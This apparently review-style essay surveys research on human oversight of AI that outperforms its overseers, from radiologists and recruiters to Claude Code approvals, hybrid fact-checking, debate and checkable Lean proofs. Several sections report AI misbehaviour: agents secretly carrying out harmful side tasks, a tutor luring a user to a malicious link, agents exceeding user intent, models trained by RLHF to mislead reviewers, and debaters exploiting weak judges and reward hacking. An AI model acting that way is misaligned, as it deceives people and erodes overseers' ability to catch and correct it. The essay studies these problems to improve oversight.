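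The radiologists moved their assessments towards the AI's, but by less than its accuracy warranted. The researchers call this "AI neglect". The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. This is the correlation neglect modelled in the theory section.

Access to the AI made radiologists more accurate when its predictions were confident, particularly predictions that a patient did not have a condition, and less accurate when its predictions were uncertain.

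Double counting could produce this pattern. Suppose that 10% of patients have pneumonia, and that a radiologist who has studied an X-ray puts this patient's chance at 30%. The AI's estimate is also 30%. If that estimate reflects nothing that she missed, the right answer is still 30%. But if she treats it as separate evidence, she will raise her own estimate to 62% and may diagnose pneumonia in someone who probably doesn't have it. If her estimate had been 5% and the AI's 1%, the same error would have taken her to about 0.5%, which would do little harm because she would have ruled out pneumonia anyway.

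Angelova and colleagues report that, in this experiment, AI predictions made correct decisions more likely only when radiologists also received contextual information. This context may give radiologists something to add to what the AI detects in the image.

Moehring also describes an experiment with fact-checkers, who saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than it would have alone. Some overrode it even when its estimate was 95%.

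Fact-checkers and radiologists both gave the AI too little weight, but apparently for different reasons. The fact-checkers erred mostly through overconfidence, acting as if their own information were much more accurate than it was. The radiologists seemed to weigh their own readings about right, which Moehring attributes to long practice, and almost all of the problem was that they underrated the AI. The researchers inferred both biases by comparing people's judgements with the best use of the available information, not by relying on people's own descriptions of how confident they felt.

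If they are right, training people to judge their own accuracy would help the fact-checkers but do little for the radiologists, who needed a better idea of how accurate the AI was. Telling them the AI's accuracy might not be enough, since this had little effect on the volunteers in Zonca and colleagues' experiment.

### Recruiters who put in less effort

A very good system can also discourage its overseer from looking carefully. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job and choose whom to interview. He built the applications from an international survey that tested mathematical ability. Recruiters had to judge candidates on that ability alone, so he could score every decision.

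Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter a perfect AI, a high-performing one, a lower-performing one or none, and told them which they had. Recruiters with a higher-quality AI judged the applications less accurately than those with a lower-quality one. Those with the lower-quality AI spent more time and effort on each application, were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically, and got better at working with the AI over the course of the task.

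He explains the result with a model in which recruiters make an effort only when they expect it to improve their decisions enough. Suppose that a recruiter can always find the right answer by studying an application closely, but does so only if she would otherwise have more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the AI is 85% likely to be right about each candidate, she studies every application and makes no mistakes. If the AI improves to 92%, she accepts all of its recommendations, and her error rate rises from zero to 8%.

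The model assumes that a person who tries hard enough is always right. Dell'Acqua argues that the tension remains if effort makes people more accurate but not perfect. But an outmatched overseer may be less accurate than the AI however hard she tries. If she doesn't look, she loses the chance to notice the cases where she knows something the AI doesn't.

Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference between the groups. They improved on the lower-quality AI's advice, but with a higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua says that thinking for themselves helped them with the lower-quality AI and harmed them when the algorithm was perfect. So low effort was not the only problem. Some recruiters also lost accuracy by departing from advice that was better than their own judgement. Greater self-confidence could explain why experienced recruiters did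 this, but that is an inference, because Dell'Acqua mainly measured decisions, time and effort.

### Programmers who approve almost everything

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands. Until August 2026, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asked most users by default to approve its commands before running them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests.

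Even an approval rate this high doesn't show over-reliance by itself, because a good overseer will approve nearly all requests if nearly all are safe. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of which are dangerous. A careful programmer might reject all ten, plus 20 that were safe but unnecessary. A careless one might reject 30 safe requests and approve all ten dangerous ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%. To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know how many of the dangerous requests the programmer approved.

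Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, so they were willing to disagree with it. They may have looked more closely at plans than at individual commands because a plan determines what they will get, whereas a command is a technical detail. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 sessions, similarly found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

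The same analysis suggests that skilled people do not always rely on AI less. An AI model rated each user's expertise in the task from the transcript. A typical instruction from an expert led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts' sessions were also about twice as likely to end in success that the researchers could verify, such as code passing its tests. Experts may delegate more because they know how to specify what they want and can check the result. The analysis did not measure self-confidence, and a skilled user may be confident in her own ability and still prefer to have the agent do the work.

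### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops.

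Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the rise in automatic approval may itself explain part of the rise in interruptions, because a user who receives no approval requests can't reject one and has to interrupt to object. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. The comparison also doesn't show how much individual users changed, because people who go on to complete 750 sessions may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

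Many interruptions are not overrides. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. The study measured users' behaviour, but not how much they trusted the agent or themselves. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it, since software is unusually easy to test.

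### Manual review compared with an automated check

In August 2026, Anthropic announced a new default in which a separate AI model reviews commands and blocks the risky ones. To justify the change, the company hired 1,053 testers to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew that Anthropic was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command.

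| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

This is much better evidence of over-reliance than the 97% approval rate, because all of these commands were dangerous. The testers would also have added little to the automated check, since they rejected about 15% of the commands that it blocked but only 5% of those that it missed. If a command had needed approval from both, the share caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

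Workload may explain part of the testers' poor performance. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, and it requires no change in what people believe about themselves or the agent. However, Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so the people who saw it after 50 requests may have been those who clicked through fastest. Fatigue also cannot fully explain the poor performance, because testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session.

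The testers also had less reason to be careful than a programmer working on her own project, because they had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic also looked at sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

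Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since it sells Claude Code and the announcement also promotes the new default as a way to let the agent work longer and produce more. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* was more reserved. It reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, while blocking only 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic wrote that switching to the check was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. In the August announcement, it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

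### Measuring whether overseers are paying attention

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of agents is largely responsible for poor oversight. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each step is safe, and agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than users can read them. Frequent requests for approval lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop looking closely at what they approve. Over time, they may lose the skills they need to step in. The position paper draws mainly on other people's research and does not test how much each problem contributes to poor oversight.

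Mitchell and colleagues warn that the problem could get worse if developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train new models. Tired users might approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and models trained on those approvals would then produce more of them. An agent might also learn which failures its users tend to miss.

They propose several ways to measure the quality of oversight directly. An organization could check whether reviewers spend less time on each decision while approving just as often, or whether they spend no more time on complicated actions than on simple ones. It could track whether they disagree with the agent less as a shift goes on. It could also plant known errors in the agent's work and count how many of them reviewers catch, as Anthropic did with its testers.

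Some of these signs are ambiguous. A reviewer may become faster because she has learned what to look for, and she may disagree less because the agent has improved. Planted errors are less ambiguous, since a reviewer who approves one has made a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start working to satisfy the measure.

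Planted errors have another limitation when the system is more capable than its overseers. Someone has to write them and know that they are wrong, so they will tend to be mistakes that people can recognize. A reviewer could catch them all and still miss the errors of an agent whose work she does not fully understand.

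## Experiments in which people oversee AI that outperforms them

When an AI system is better at a task than the people who oversee it, letting them make the final decision usually produces worse results than using the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

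Differences are given in standard deviations, which puts results from different tasks on one scale. When the AI was better alone, people and AI together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone, but 0.74 better than people alone. When people were better alone, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it gave its answer, made no clear difference to whether the combination beat the better of the two alone.

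A person's skill at a task affects whether they can improve on an AI's accuracy. In one set of results, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone were right about 55% of the reviews and 81% of the birds. With the AI's help, they reached 69% on the reviews, which was worse than the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust themselves. But even people who were equally good at judging when to trust themselves would have found it harder to beat the AI on the reviews. If their mistakes were independent of the AI's, they were right in only about 31% of their disagreements with it, so they had to override it very selectively to improve on its accuracy.

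The overall pattern has held for newer AI. In October 2026 the same researchers released *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of 420 papers on generative AI in which AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. *AutoAnalysis* gives no separate figure for cases where the AI alone did better than people alone, so it doesn't show whether people now reduce a stronger AI's performance by more or less than before.

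Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but researchers have directly tested one way of dividing the work in oversight tasks.

### Giving people only the cases the AI is unsure about

Hybridization uses the AI's answer on some cases and people's answers on others. For example, Fügener and colleagues had an AI pass images to people when its confidence was low. Jain and colleagues tried hybridization with their fact-checking system, which is right on 87.7% of statements.

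The statements were 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model. The fact-checker made 50 attempts at checking each sentence. In each attempt, it listed the sentence's claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers discarded badly formatted attempts, took the most common verdict as the fact-checker's answer, and used the share of attempts that agreed with that answer as its confidence.

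Next, 475 online workers rated the same sentences without the AI's help, with five or six ratings per sentence on average. The majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for what appears to be the same majority vote.)

The researchers then kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority's verdict for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

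That is a gain of about 30 sentences over the AI alone. The gain is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result. The arrangement also gave people no chance to correct most of the AI's errors. The reported percentages imply that the AI made about 236 errors, of which about 125 were in sentences above the threshold, where human verdicts did not count.

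Hybridization also did without the raters' self-confidence. They stated how confident they were in each rating, but the researchers did not use these answers.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues next asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They gave nine groups different parts of the fact-checker's output, while a tenth group worked without help. These are the results for three of the groups on the 280 sentences. The 45% figure is an estimate from the other numbers.

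| What raters saw | Right when the AI's verdict was right | Right when the AI's verdict was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

The full output helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong. Only the group that saw search results and quotations without a verdict was clearly more accurate overall than the group without help.

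People can adopt an AI's verdict without working out the answer themselves, and reasoning or a confidence score makes the verdict more persuasive whether or not it is correct. Raters' accuracy on the AI's mistakes fell by a statistically clear amount when they saw its overall verdict with reasoning or a confidence score, but not when they saw the verdict alone. Quotations are less risky because they come word for word from web pages, so they can support the right answer even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. This matters more after hybridization, because the AI's verdict is wrong on about 40% of the sentences that people still have to judge.

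Warnings and financial incentives did not eliminate over-reliance. Every group with AI help read that the information could be misleading. In a further experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but they still over-relied on the full output.

When the researchers collected enough ratings from people who saw only the search results and quotations, the majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Using those verdicts raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. But the researchers had opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, so some of these raters had more practice than the unaided raters who produced the 89.3% result.

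A later round suggests that practice mattered a great deal. Unaided individual raters were now right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Hybridization was almost equally accurate with their majority verdicts (90.3%) and with those of people who saw the quotations (90.5%). Showing raters the full output with a confidence score now lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. As people get better at a task, following a wrong verdict more often means giving up a right answer of their own.

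### A wider range of tasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether hybridization works beyond fact-checking. They used 1,586 items from eight sources, including graduate-level science questions, questions about long passages, and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The AI was GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and 420 online workers supplied the human answers.

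The researchers set their rules using 40% of the items and tested them on the other 952. The AI was right on 68.9% of these, the human majority on 49.9%, and the best hybrid on 69.3%. The hybrid's 0.4-point gain over the AI is about four items, and the researchers estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

The AI was wrong and the human majority right on 8.9% of items, so a perfect choice between them would have added only about nine points to the AI's accuracy. If people's mistakes had been independent of the AI's, that share would have been about 16%.

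Low AI confidence was also a poor way to find those items. On the 122 test items where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and the human majority 35.2%. Most of these items were hard for everyone, whereas in Jain and colleagues' experiment, people did better than the AI on the cases where it was least confident.

An overseer's self-confidence might help separate the two kinds of case. Xu and colleagues tested this with rules based on people's stated confidence, corrected to match how often people had been right on other items.

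| When the human majority's answer replaces the AI's | Right on all 952 items | Right on the 122 least confident |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 68.9% | 37.7% |
| When the AI's confidence is low | 69.2% | 40.2% |
| When the AI's confidence is low and people's is high | 69.3% | 36.1% |
| When the AI's confidence is low and no higher than people's | 69.3% | 41.8% |
| Whenever it is right and the AI's is wrong | About 78% | 53.3% |

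Adding human confidence improved the result by about one item in 952. On the smaller set, one way of using confidence gained two items and another lost five. These results are discouraging for the cutoff rule, which requires calibrated confidence. The ratings were roughly calibrated after the correction but rarely identified the cases in which people could have improved on the AI.

The researchers also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 items, this raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came on items where the AI's own answer was right. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on those items and by a statistically unclear 5.3 points where the AI was wrong, but the margins of error overlap, so this difference is only suggestive. Participants also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount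 the second, even when the second was correct. The accuracy of majority votes rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

### Debate, cross-examination and critique

Another approach is debate, in which two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Each system can win by pointing out flaws in the other's answer, so the judge doesn't have to find them unaided. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

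*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as early supersonic aircraft. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and chose again, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Others questioned a single AI consultant, which defended either the true or the false statement, and their accuracy changed little (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

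The gain from debate is statistically significant but easy to overstate, because the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only about eight points above it. They started that low partly because the researchers made sure that about half of them held a mistaken belief about the topic. Another AI model, GPT-5.2, picked the true statement 84.9% of the time without reading any debate. Judges would have done much better by taking its answer, but that doesn't help someone who needs to find out whether an AI can be trusted.

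After a debate, judges' more confident judgements were more often correct. Across the debate and group experiments, 61.3% of all judgements were correct, compared with 75% of those made with at least 85% confidence. An overseer could therefore give more weight to confident judgements, but should not treat the stated confidence as the probability of being correct. People who were less confident beforehand also seemed to gain more from the debate, though the difference could be due to chance.

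Pooling several judges' votes helped more than having the judges discuss the debate. The accuracy of the pooled votes rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it when votes were weighted by confidence, and from 43.1% to 62.5% when they were weighted equally. Group discussion added nothing to what people had gained from reading the debate.

One of Jain and colleagues' ten groups used a simpler kind of debate. Raters saw two complete outputs, one with the case that a sentence was accurate and one with the case that it was not. This prevented over-reliance, but it didn't help them when the AI was right. They had about twice as much text to read as any other group, and some may have ignored it.

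In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each answered four hard two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned an older OpenAI model, and answered again. They knew the model was right most of the time. The researchers had picked questions so that its initial answer was right on exactly three of the four.

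People were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking to the model, compared with 75% for the model alone. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers finished at 73%, and the rest finished at 69%. Reading the arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but it also made them move less towards the model's answer in general. The overall benefit was not statistically clear.

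These experiments also show what successful overseers do. In 72 cases, people ended with the right answer although the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of those, the model simply changed its answer during the conversation. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from its replies to different questions. A contradiction gives an overseer reason to doubt an answer even if she knows little about law or medicine.

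In a second study, Recchia and colleagues had participants check long answers from GPT-4 by searching online. Participants became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. An overseer who researches an answer may therefore feel surer of an error than one who doesn't.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. In the reanalysis, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model did worse on factual questions. Recchia and colleagues think that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. This works well while people know things that the model doesn't, but that becomes rarer as models improve.

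Earlier debate experiments had mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues, short debates did not help people answer questions about long passages, but longer debates worked better than a single consultant when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Debate may help most when the AI has information the judge lacks. Jain and colleagues cite research on critiques from CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for mistakes in other models' code. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but, as with advice, people working with it did no better than the AI alone.

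### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Shi and colleagues warn that this can reward answers that only seem right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using programming tasks and questions about long passages. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer.

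Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs. Nobody had set out to train the models to mislead. The time limit probably made mistakes easier to miss, but overseers at work also have limited time.

Training on human approval can make a system's errors look right to the reviewer, as in the theory section's example. This is a different problem from ordinary over-reliance. Trust based on past approvals would then be misplaced, because those approvals would include errors people had missed.

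Researchers have since tried using debate during training, mostly with AI judges. Carro and colleagues summarize two results from 2026. In one, training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, a different team found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI's feedback. Reward hacking is when a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four oversight games, in which debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

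### How oversight differs from taking advice

Most evidence on self-confidence comes from experiments in which people took advice on short questions. These experiments leave out or control several conditions that overseers face.

Lack of feedback may be one reason people working with AI fail to outperform the better of the two alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' first meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants the right answers. In those ten, people and AI together did 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, compared with 0.17 worse in the others. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, with the combination doing 0.30 standard deviations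 better with feedback and 0.31 worse without it.

Berger and colleagues argue that researchers have therefore been too pessimistic about combining people and AI, since most experiments gave people no chance to learn. That may be right for jobs where people soon find out whether they or the AI were correct. But an overseer whom the AI outperforms often never finds out, so the experiments without feedback are the better guide to her situation. None of the 74 papers varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies could also explain the result.

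Overseers also have to judge much longer outputs. Jain and colleagues had people judge single sentences because reliable labels for whole answers were harder to get. If a team judged each sentence with 91.3% accuracy, the best result in that study, and its mistakes were independent, it would judge every sentence of a 20-sentence answer correctly only about 16% of the time. When an agent takes hundreds of actions, the overseer also has to decide which ones to check.

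In most advice experiments, the advisors made mistakes by accident or because the experimenters told them to, but an AI system under oversight might be pursuing a hidden aim. Xu and colleagues included 106 transcripts of agents that had been told to do an ordinary office task and secretly carry out a harmful one. The agent succeeded at both in 71 of them. The human majority correctly judged whether the agent's behaviour was suspicious on 42.2% of the test items, and the AI did so on 57.8%. Always answering yes would have been correct for about 67% of all the transcripts.

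Across the three sets of transcripts about deception, the AI's confidence did not indicate whether its judgement was right. Its sensitivity was about 0.5 on the scale introduced at the start. Confidence-based hybridization can't find the AI's mistakes in such cases, however well it works on fact-checking.

Dividing the work into smaller pieces also failed there. In another of their experiments, the AI split each item into small questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to people. All 17 deception items in this test ended with the wrong answer. One transcript showed an AI tutor trying to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI that divided up the work wrote ten questions about topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was acting suspiciously.

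In the conversations with tutors, people caught attempts to talk someone into giving away information, while the AI caught technical threats such as suspicious links. This suggests assigning cases by the kind of threat rather than by anyone's confidence, although the evidence comes from a small number of disagreements.

Overseers also have an advantage over people who are just taking advice, because they can sometimes demand output that is easy to check. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes having AI systems work together to reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler points that a judge can verify. It argues that good oversight will depend more on the procedure that produces an answer than on how closely the judge scrutinizes it.

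### Proofs that a computer can check

The clearest case of a procedure that replaces the overseer's judgement is in mathematics, where an overseer can ask an AI system to write its proof in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check it.

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. The author writes out every definition and step, and a small program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already accepted. Acceptance doesn't depend on how convincing the argument sounds or whether the reader could have found it herself.

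Suppose a mathematician reads an AI model's proof, which no computer has checked, and is 90% sure that a step is wrong. She has to weigh her confidence against the model's record, as the override formula describes, and allow for the chance that she has misunderstood a better mathematician. If Lean had accepted the proof, she could conclude that she had misread the step. She might still want to follow up her doubt to understand the argument, but she could accept the theorem without resolving it.

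She would still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every whole number that is both even and odd has some remarkable property. This theorem would be worthless because it is true only because no such numbers exist. Catching this takes some expertise, but a statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, and she can compare them with the problem she wanted solved.

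Programmers can use the same method when they can state exactly what a piece of code must do. But a fact-checker has no formal statement to test a sentence against, and someone watching an agent for sabotage can't list in advance everything it must not do.
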